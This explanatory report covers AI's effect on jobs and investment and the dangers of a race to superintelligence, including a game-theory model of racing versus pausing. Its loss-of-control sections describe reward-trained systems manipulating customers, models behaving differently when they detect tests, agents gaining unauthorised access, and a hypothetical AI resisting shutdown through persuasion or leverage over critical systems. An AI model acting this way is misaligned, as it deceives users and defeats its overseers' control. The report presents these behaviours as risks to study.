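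Past crashes suggest how bad a crash in AI investment might be. When the internet boom ended in 2000, share prices collapsed, but American unemployment rose only from about 4 percent to a little over 6 percent by 2003. After the 2008 financial crisis it reached 10 percent, largely because the losses fell on banks that the whole economy relied on for credit. The danger from AI therefore depends as much on who has lent the money as on how much companies have spent. If AI investment stopped, the direct loss would be up to 2 percent of output, and foreign chip makers would bear part of it. That could easily cause a recession, but a depression would require a wider failure of credit.

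The boom is currently supporting the American labour market. Hindustan Times reports that factories added 101,000 jobs between January and October 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and that construction firms added 95,000 after cutting 4,000. It attributes part of these gains to AI and data centres. A crash would put many of those jobs at risk.

Borrowing has also become more expensive. In early December the US government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years, and investors widely expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise its main rate to about 4.1 percent because inflation was above its target and rising (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026)). When rates are higher, a new data centre must earn more revenue to justify its cost. Higher rates would also give the central bank room to cut in a slump, though it would hesitate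 to do so while prices were still rising quickly. None of this means that a crash has started, and the record pace of construction suggests that it hasn't.

### American unemployment in late 2026

Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but the monthly figure is volatile. Economists estimate that the country now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep pace with its working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024, according to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026). Employers had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month so far in 2026.

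The low unemployment rate could be misleading, because the official count includes only people who are looking for work. The labour force shrank by about a million in a year, but the figures give little support to the idea that AI drove people to stop looking. In November the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million, IBTimes UK reports. Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirements and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration.

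Layoffs are very low too. In the last week of November, new claims for unemployment benefits in the US were the lowest in more than 57 years. There were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person. But The Standard adds that uncertainty, some of it about AI, was discouraging companies from filling those vacancies, and that young Americans were almost locked out of the labour market. Hourly wages grew by only 3 percent over the year, the smallest rise in almost six years.

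Studies that look for AI's effect on the whole labour market have found little. Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared this with the pace of change after the arrival of computers and the internet. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) reports that the recent changes did not look much different from the earlier ones and were already well under way in 2021. That comparison is more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

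In a newer and more specific analysis for Anthropic, from July 2026, Peter McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second. But the comparison would probably miss an important group, graduates who cannot find a first job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to occupations by their last job.

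### Are young workers losing out?

The strongest sign of harm concerns those people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The study sorts occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up, and compares the number of people employed at each age.

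Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The more exposed occupations therefore employ about 19 percent fewer young people than if their employment had also grown by 10 percent. A year earlier, this gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer beginners, rather than because they dismissed more of them.

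*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds something similar in government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. The paper describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which slightly weakens the case that AI caused it, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

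In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as a better explanation. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so a firm gains less by training them. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to tell apart because jobs that suit one tend to suit the other. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

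To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI or remote work alone, each seemed to explain a fall of about 5 percentage points in beginners' share of new hires in jobs with high exposure, relative to jobs with low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. They also found that employers who had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer beginners.

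The timing of the decline supports them. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that their gap remains when they account for remote work, using data from Lambert and Schindler among other sources. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, a pattern that remote work does not obviously explain. It also kept widening until June 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they cannot yet tell how much of the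 gap AI caused.

Remote work explains well why the decline started when it did, but explains less convincingly why the gap grew in 2026. Both causes may contribute. Forked Lightning suggests that the pandemic split junior office work into separate, digital tasks, which AI could take over more easily.

Not every firm uses AI to replace beginners. Ryan Close, who runs Bartesian, a Chicago maker of cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI tools let him hire junior staff in place of senior executives, whose share of his workforce had fallen from 50 to 10 percent in five years. One company's experience doesn't outweigh payroll records for millions of people, but it shows that the effect on beginners depends partly on managers' choices.

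If beginners are losing jobs in occupations exposed to AI, many seem to be finding other work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study was 7.3 percent, according to Infobae, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 percent for the summers since 2022. It had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

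Their result is compatible with the ADP figures. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment is lower in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment is not higher. The graduate still has wages to spend, which at least partly prevents the loss of programming jobs from reducing demand, though those wages may be much lower. Fairlie and Wu warn that 2026 may have been the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show, and that graduates from 2027 onwards could fare worse.

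AI seems more likely to have affected programming than any other occupation. According to The Decoder, researchers at the Federal Reserve Board found that growth in American programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT appeared. After three years, there were about 500,000 fewer of these jobs than the researchers would have expected. They cautioned against reading this as a count of lost jobs. The number of programmers was still growing, and the estimate depends on how fast it would have grown without AI, which is hard to judge after the hiring rush of 2021 and 2022.

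New jobs may also be harder to see than lost ones. Esposito and Zhang found no relation between AI exposure and either job losses at existing firms or job creation at new ones up to early 2026. They note that slow adoption would produce this result, and so would AI having no effect at all. But they cite studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10 to 20 percent in fields where AI can do much of the work of founding a company. Payroll statistics will show those businesses only once they hire people, if they do. (Both authors work for the AI company micro1, which gives them some interest in an optimistic answer.)

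### What it would take to destroy an economy

The Great Depression is the usual standard for economic ruin. Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by more than a quarter, prices fell by about as much, thousands of banks failed and unemployment reached roughly 25 percent. With today's labour force, the same rate would mean about 43 million unemployed people, six times the present number. American output is now growing, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

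AI could also cause unemployment as high as in the 1930s without the fall in output. People without wages could suffer just as much, but governments would have more to share out than they had in 1933. In a full collapse, output would fall too, either because lost wages had sharply reduced demand or because a financial crash had sharply reduced credit.

Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates who signed "We Must Act Now", told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2026 that unemployment in the United States could triple over the next decade, NDTV Profit reported. He called this a worst case, and it assumes that AI adoption continues on its present path while policymakers and businesses do nothing. He thinks companies could design AI that makes workers better at their jobs, and that governments could use taxes to encourage companies to keep their staff. He was less hopeful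 that training AI systems would provide enough new work. The company Mercor has a network of more than 100,000 people who do this, but Acemoglu considers that few compared with the number AI could replace.

Tripling the present unemployment rate would bring it to about 12 percent, higher than the peak after 2008 but less than half the peak of the Depression. About 13.6 million more people would be unemployed than now. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a rise of about 114,000 a month. The labour force shrank by more than that, 178,000, in November 2026 alone, so even Acemoglu's worst case could be hard to spot in the monthly figures at first.

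## How a race could destroy those who run it

A race to superintelligence could ruin even a country with a thriving economy. Two papers, one by Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) and one by Katzke and Futerman (almost two years earlier), explain in detail how this might happen, and both include war and loss of control among the dangers. Rendall and colleagues add the risk of losing, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. Katzke and Futerman do not count defeat as a separate danger because fear of defeat is the argument for racing that they criticise. They add the danger that the winner's AI would put so much power in a few hands that democracy could not survive, which Rendall and colleagues cover in one sentence about "internal dictators".

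They describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers that a state must get past. A rival might attack before the AI was finished, the state might lose control of it afterwards, and concentrated power would become a danger only if the state kept control. If a state had an 80 percent chance of getting past each barrier it reached, it would have about a 51 percent chance of getting past all three. If it also had only an even chance of finishing before its rival, its chance of winning safely would be about 26 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows how several moderate risks can combine into a large one.

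### From haste to loss of control

Developers can build a powerful AI faster if they do not have to make it safe. A government or company that badly wants to be first therefore has a reason to move engineers and computers away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that rivals would find it harder to do safety research together, and that secrecy would keep the public from debating the risks.

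The least careful competitor could also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five developers each have an unsafe system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release its system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to build a frontier model, so the number of developers who matter is much smaller.

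Hurried developers are more likely to miss a flaw in what their AI has learned to pursue. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for good results. The reward affects what the system does, but developers cannot easily tell why the system does it. For example, a customer-service AI that earns a reward whenever a customer marks a complaint as solved might learn to solve complaints, or it might learn to talk customers into marking them as solved. Both would earn the same reward in training. Tests are supposed to reveal the difference, but frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result.

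More money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal might take resources that people need. Stephen Hawking compared this to an engineer who has no malice towards ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. People would try to stop such a system, but Rendall and colleagues think it could persuade them to leave it running, or could break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It might also send its code to weak governments and promise to help them dominate the world.

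Researchers have already observed AI systems that deceive people. In 2026, AI agents under test gained access to outside companies' systems without permission, though ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that the developers had deliberately removed safeguards for those tests. The claim that more capable systems would use deception and unauthorized access to gain lasting power is an inference, and the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can stop is a forecast. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

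### From fear of defeat to war

Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other largely because the victim could strike back. Submarines and mobile missile launchers make this threat credible, since an attacker can't be sure of finding them all. A superintelligence that could find them all, or shoot down the missiles that survived, would remove that protection. A rival that expected this would have to act before the AI was finished.

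Katzke and Futerman think the rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The war could escalate anyway. Supporters of racing give the rival reason to worry by saying openly that the winner would dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it.

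A rival that stole the leader's AI by spying could keep up without attacking. But the leader would then have paid for its rival's AI as well as its own. If the leader tightened security enough to stop the theft, the rival would have fewer alternatives to an attack.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rival did not understand what superintelligence would mean, did not know how close the state was to building it, or expected to win the race itself. A rival that did not understand this would not be racing, so the state would have no reason to race against it. Secrecy would probably fail because the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment. A rival would expect to win only if the race were very close.

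This weakens the argument that racing is good for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. A country a year ahead, for instance, could stop for six months to check its work and still be ahead. But a rival that far behind would have the strongest reason to attack, and if the race were close enough to reassure the rival, the leader would have no time to pause. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use a lead this way, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

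Rendall and colleagues are less convinced than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would start a war. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be extremely risky, especially while its research looked harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see that another country's AI was already improving itself very rapidly. They also worry that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

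War could also start because both sides expected to win it. Governments can count a rival's missiles but have no reliable way to measure what its AI can do. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects a war to be worth 55, and no division of the territory would give both that much. If they agreed that the chances were 60 and 40, the stronger state would expect 55 from a war and the weaker 35. Any deal that gave the stronger state between 55 and 65 would then be better than war for both.

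Automation could make the mistake harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues fear that a state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. Several governments have given assurances that they won't do this, but others might not follow their example.

States have gone to war before to stop a rival from becoming too strong. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor because it feared that Iraq would build nuclear weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is a poor guide to how China and the United States would treat each other. It is therefore an inference that fear would lead one of them to attack the other, and still a forecast that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

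### From victory to the end of free government

The winner's AI might do exactly what its controllers wanted, but Katzke and Futerman ask who those controllers would be. They might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services. An AI that could defeat foreign armies could also help this small group overcome opposition at home.

A country that races to build a superintelligence to protect its democracy from a foreign dictatorship could lose that democracy to a coup. Coup plotters ordinarily need soldiers and officials, many of whom can refuse to obey, but plotters with a superintelligence might not need them. The AI's designers could try to prevent this by making it refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, but they would first have to settle which laws or principles should override its operators' instructions. A hurried, secret project would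 have little time for that work and no public debate about it.

A serious objection is that armies in stable democracies could already overthrow their governments but don't, so law and custom might also restrain the people who control an AI. But those restraints depend on many people who can refuse to take part, and a superintelligence could make their refusal matter less.

Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, expects a government that gets nearly all of its national income from AI companies to have little need for its people. Angelo (2026) quotes him in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*: "This is the last moment that human political power will matter." But an elected government would still need votes, so people who lost their economic power would keep their political power unless elections also stopped working.

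People who do not fear rogue AI can still worry about concentrated power. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown, but TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes his view that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will control so much of the information people receive. Authoritarian rulers worry about what AI could do to their own power. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has written that AI might weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country, according to GZERO Media.

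Governments already use AI to watch people. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that China had used its AI to monitor the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. Nobody has used AI to seize control of a democracy. The claim that a small group could do so is an inference, and it depends on the same forecast of overwhelming power as the argument about war.

### The warnings of 2026

Most people who have publicly warned about an AI race fear losing control of AI. At an international AI summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Stuart Russell said it would be "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports his claim that some chief executives had told him privately that they wanted to disarm but could not do so "unilaterally". Russell said others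 had said the same in public, and outsiders can check only those public statements.

Harris had described the same pressure on a podcast in November 2025 as "a kind of competitive logic that self-reinforces itself", and said it pushed everyone to take the most shortcuts and care the least about safety. That claim goes too far, because competition has not made OpenAI and Anthropic ignore safety altogether. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some of their testing after the incidents of summer 2026.

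The most widely seen warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. According to Coxon, quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, people at Anthropic understand the danger but carry on because they do not trust anyone else to build the technology carefully. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake.

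Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, had similar fears about self-improvement.

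The heads of the companies followed within days. Dario Amodei wrote of "serious" risks, Sam Altman said AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk repeated his view from 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, as saying Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

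Coxon and Hubinger are good witnesses to what people inside the companies believe and why they keep working. Their evidence supports the claim that competition makes people accept risks they would rather avoid. It gives much less support to their claims about the size of those risks, because nobody has a tested method of calculating the chance of human extinction. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate by someone who knows the technology well.

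### Huang's and Bremmer's objections

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science". In an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He was answering Coxon, who had written that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate covers several more years, so both Huang and Hubinger could be right. If no scientific method can produce a figure of 10 percent, the same objection applies to Huang's figure of zero.

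Huang thinks existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry are enough. These laws give companies a good reason to prevent damage they could be made to pay for. But they are much less useful against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and they do not restrain a foreign government.

He is also suspicious of people who build AI and say that it might end the world. "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons," he said, though he admitted he did not know what those reasons were. He suspects that the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). That would be a strange reason for Amodei to propose letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, since that would increase scrutiny of them.

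Huang's interest is even stronger here than in the debate about jobs, because a slowdown would probably reduce sales of the chips that have raised Nvidia's market value to $5.3 trillion. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely. That gives him a reason to prevent accidents that would put customers off, but much less reason to support a slowdown that would cost Nvidia money now, even if it improved safety later.

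Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, thinks the argument that AI could cause extinction is vague. When pressed for details, Coxon suggested that AI might create a new virus or attack critical infrastructure. Bremmer replies that such events could kill people without ending civilisation. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor with no obvious stake in chip sales, told ABC News that extinction gets more attention than its likelihood justifies.

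Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can also be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But that confidence comes from a record of many earlier games, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. The vagueness of the threat is therefore a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, including very low ones.

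Bremmer also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had much to gain from alarm in September, when both were preparing to sell shares. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which could excite investors. Calls for a slowdown also suited the companies, which were struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. These motives are plausible for the executives but don't explain Coxon's warning well, since he was leaving the industry. He said that executives sound calmer in public than in private, although outsiders cannot verify that. Bremmer accepts that the risks are real and wants an independent international body to manage them, as central banks manage risks to the financial system.

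Huang and Bremmer mainly answer people who fear that AI will escape control, and their objections do little to rule out the other dangers. A government might go to war over an AI that would never have worked, and a small group could use a fully obedient AI to seize power.

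## When fear of falling behind makes racing the best reply

A government that fears its rival may race despite the danger of war, loss of control or dictatorship. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunt version of this argument from a tweet by Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises and disputes a more careful version of the argument. In this version, the United States would fall behind in a contest for supremacy if it stopped while China continued, so racing is its best choice even if both governments know that the race could end in catastrophe. The paper cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned in 2025 that a halt by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's evidence was that Eddie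 Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

Whether the argument is right depends on how bad defeat would be, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how much a second country joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe.

### A model of two states

The following model is this report's own illustration. Nobody has measured the numbers in it, and they only show how the reasoning works.

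Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it wins, which is worth *W* to it and −*W* to the state that paused. If both pause, they stay level, which is worth 0 to each. If both race, they either finish level or have equal chances of winning, so racing is also worth 0 to each on average.

Racing can also cause a shared catastrophe, which strikes both states no matter which one caused it. Each state then loses *C*, and neither gets the prize. The probability of catastrophe is *q*₁ if one state races, *q*₂ if both do, and 0 if neither does.

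Each state compares its choices by their expected payoffs, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose *W* is 10, *C* is 100 and *q*₁ is 5 percent. A state that races alone has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100 in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. The state that paused faces the same risk of catastrophe and a 95 percent chance of losing 10 through defeat, so its expected payoff is −9.5 − 5 = −14.5.

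| What the states do | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 |
| A races, B pauses | (1 − *q*₁)*W* − *q*₁*C* |
| A pauses, B races | −(1 − *q*₁)*W* − *q*₁*C* |
| Both race | −*q*₂*C* |

If B races, A does better to race as well when −*q*₂*C* is greater than −(1 − *q*₁)*W* − *q*₁*C*. Adding *q*₂*C* and (1 − *q*₁)*W* to both sides gives the condition for joining a race:

(1 − *q*₁)*W* > (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*C*

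The left side is the expected harm from defeat that A avoids by racing. The right side is the expected harm from the added risk of catastrophe when a second player joins a race already under way.

If B pauses, A can have 0 by pausing too. It does better to race only if its payoff from racing alone is above 0, which gives the condition for starting a race:

(1 − *q*₁)*W* > *q*₁*C*

A state that starts a race creates all of the danger, so it has to weigh that full danger against the prize. B's payoffs mirror A's, so the same conditions apply to B.

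### Four games from one model

With *W* at 10 and *C* at 100, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat. Changing only the two probabilities can produce four different games. Each table below lists A's expected payoff first and B's second.

Suppose that *q*₁ is 5 percent and *q*₂ is 10 percent.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| **A races** | 4.5, −14.5 | −10, −10 |

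If B pauses, A gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by pausing; if B races, A gets −10 by racing and −14.5 by pausing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for both, and each ends up with −10, though both would get 0 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the same game as the bakers who both open on Sundays. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). The name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other.

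*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about autonomous weapons. A defence minister would most like to build up a fleet of armed drones while the rival limits its own. The second-best outcome is limits on both sides, the third is an arms race, and the worst is to limit the fleet while the rival builds one up.

Now suppose that a lone race is more dangerous, with *q*₁ at 15 percent and *q*₂ at 20 percent.

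| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −23.5, −6.5 |
| **A races** | −6.5, −23.5 | −20, −20 |

A now does worse by starting a race, but if B races, A still does better to race too. Both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria, and both states prefer the one in which they both pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau that Jervis applied to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who expects the others to chase hares does better to chase one too. The bakers with small children are playing the same game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

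Pausing can be A's better choice even if it doesn't fully trust B to pause. In this table, racing leaves A 3.5 better off than pausing if B races, and 6.5 worse off if B pauses. A therefore does better to pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is more than 35 percent.

In the third game, racing is fairly safe if only one state does it (*q*₁ is 5 percent) but very dangerous if both do (*q*₂ is 20 percent), perhaps because each pushes the other to cut its safety tests.

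| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| **A races** | 4.5, −14.5 | −20, −20 |

A does better to race if B pauses, but if B races, A does better to accept a probable defeat than to quadruple the danger. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that each driver should do the opposite of what the other seems likely to do. The winner is the driver who convinces the other that she is more willing to crash. Nuclear crises are the textbook example.

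Trust has the opposite effect in chicken. A gains 4.5 by racing if B pauses and loses 5.5 by racing if B races, so it should race if it thinks B is more than 55 percent likely to pause. A reputation for caution encourages a state's rival to race, so leaders have a reason to sound determined even if they have private doubts. If both sides' statements commit them to racing, both get the worst result in the table.

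Finally, suppose that *q*₁ is 20 percent and *q*₂ is 30 percent.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −28 | −30, −30 |

Pausing is now the dominant strategy. If B races anyway, perhaps because its leaders have misjudged the danger, A gets −28 by pausing, which is bad but still better than the −30 it would get by racing too.

### Why a large danger may fail to deter

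In both the stag hunt and chicken, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both states race. But a state whose rival is racing should race too in the stag hunt and hold back in chicken, because the games differ in how much of that danger already exists when only the rival races.

| Game | Prize gained or defeat avoided, (1 − *q*₁)*W* | Cost of joining a race, (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*C* | Cost of starting a race, *q*₁*C* | Best reply to a racing rival | Best reply to a pausing rival |
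|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9.5 | 5 | 5 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 8.5 | 5 | 15 | Race | Pause |
| Chicken | 9.5 | 15 | 5 | Pause | Race |
| Pausing is dominant | 8 | 10 | 20 | Pause | Pause |

If a rival is already racing, the only catastrophic risk that affects a state's choice is the risk it would add by joining, because pausing can't remove the risk the rival has created. Suppose the probability of catastrophe were 60 percent with one state racing and 62 percent with two. Hardly anyone would call that an acceptable gamble, but if B were racing, A would get −64 by pausing and −62 by racing. If the added risk were zero, *C* would cancel out of the condition for joining a race, and even a catastrophe a thousand times worse would not change A's reply. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a model of when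 to deploy AGI.

Once its rival is racing, a government will therefore stay out only if it believes that its own entry would make a catastrophe much more likely, and proof that a race is dangerous is not enough to show that. If *q*₁ is 5 percent, for instance, pausing becomes the best reply only when entry adds more than 9.5 percentage points of risk.

How much risk a second racing state adds depends on how it would contribute to disaster. If the first superintelligence could defeat any that came later, only the winner's AI would matter, and a second racer would add danger only by making the winner hurry. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat later ones but leaves out the effect of hurrying, so a second racer adds no risk in its model.

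If instead each state's AI could cause a catastrophe on its own, a second racer would add a second hazard. Suppose each of two independent projects has a 15 percent chance of disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 27.75 percent, so the second project adds 12.75 percentage points of risk. Joining the race would then add 12.75 to A's expected loss from disaster while avoiding an expected loss of 8.5 from defeat. The game would no longer be a stag hunt, because pausing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. When the hazards are independent and equal, the added risk is *q*₁(1 − *q*₁), and the condition for joining a race simplifies to *W* > *q*₁*C*. With the present numbers, a state should join only if each project's chance of disaster is below 10 percent.

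Two hurried projects are probably more likely than one to produce an AI that escapes control, but a state that keeps up may have less reason to attack its rival than a state that has fallen far behind. The danger of war could therefore make the added risk from a second project larger or smaller.

### Losses that a country bears alone

During the making of the first atomic bomb, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Calculations before the test put the chance very low. Such a catastrophe would have been shared even by countries with no bomb programme, whereas the money the United States spent on the bomb was a loss to Americans alone. Losses that a country bears alone affect its decision to race much more than shared losses do.

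Suppose each racing state suffers an economic loss *E*, whether or not a catastrophe follows, and a pausing state does not. The loss might come from mass layoffs or from a crash in AI investment. Racing is then the best reply to a racing rival when

(1 − *q*₁)*W* − *E* > (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*C*

and the best reply to a pausing rival when

(1 − *q*₁)*W* − *E* > *q*₁*C*

With *E* at 6, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma change as follows.

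| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14.5, −1.5 |
| **A races** | −1.5, −14.5 | −16, −16 |

Each state now does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. In this example, any economic loss above 4.5 is enough to end the race. An expected loss of 10 from catastrophe when both states raced did not deter them, but an economic loss of 6 does. This is because a state that pauses avoids all of its own economic loss, but only half of the danger if its rival keeps racing.

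Real economic losses cross borders. If American AI did bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeepers in a country that had paused could lose their customers too. A crash in AI shares would hurt foreign investors and chip makers. Suppose a pausing state suffers half of *E* when its rival races, while a racing state still loses 6 in all. A then saves only 3 by pausing against a racing rival, so racing is again its best reply, with a payoff of −16 rather than −17.5. If B pauses, A can still avoid the whole loss by pausing, so it has no reason to start a race. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. Economic damage, like the danger of catastrophe, deters a state only as far as the state can avoid it by pausing.

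*E* can also be negative. AI investment was supporting American construction and factory jobs in 2026, so a pause might have eliminated jobs immediately, while mass displacement of workers by AI was still a forecast. A government facing an election could easily count the race as an economic gain.

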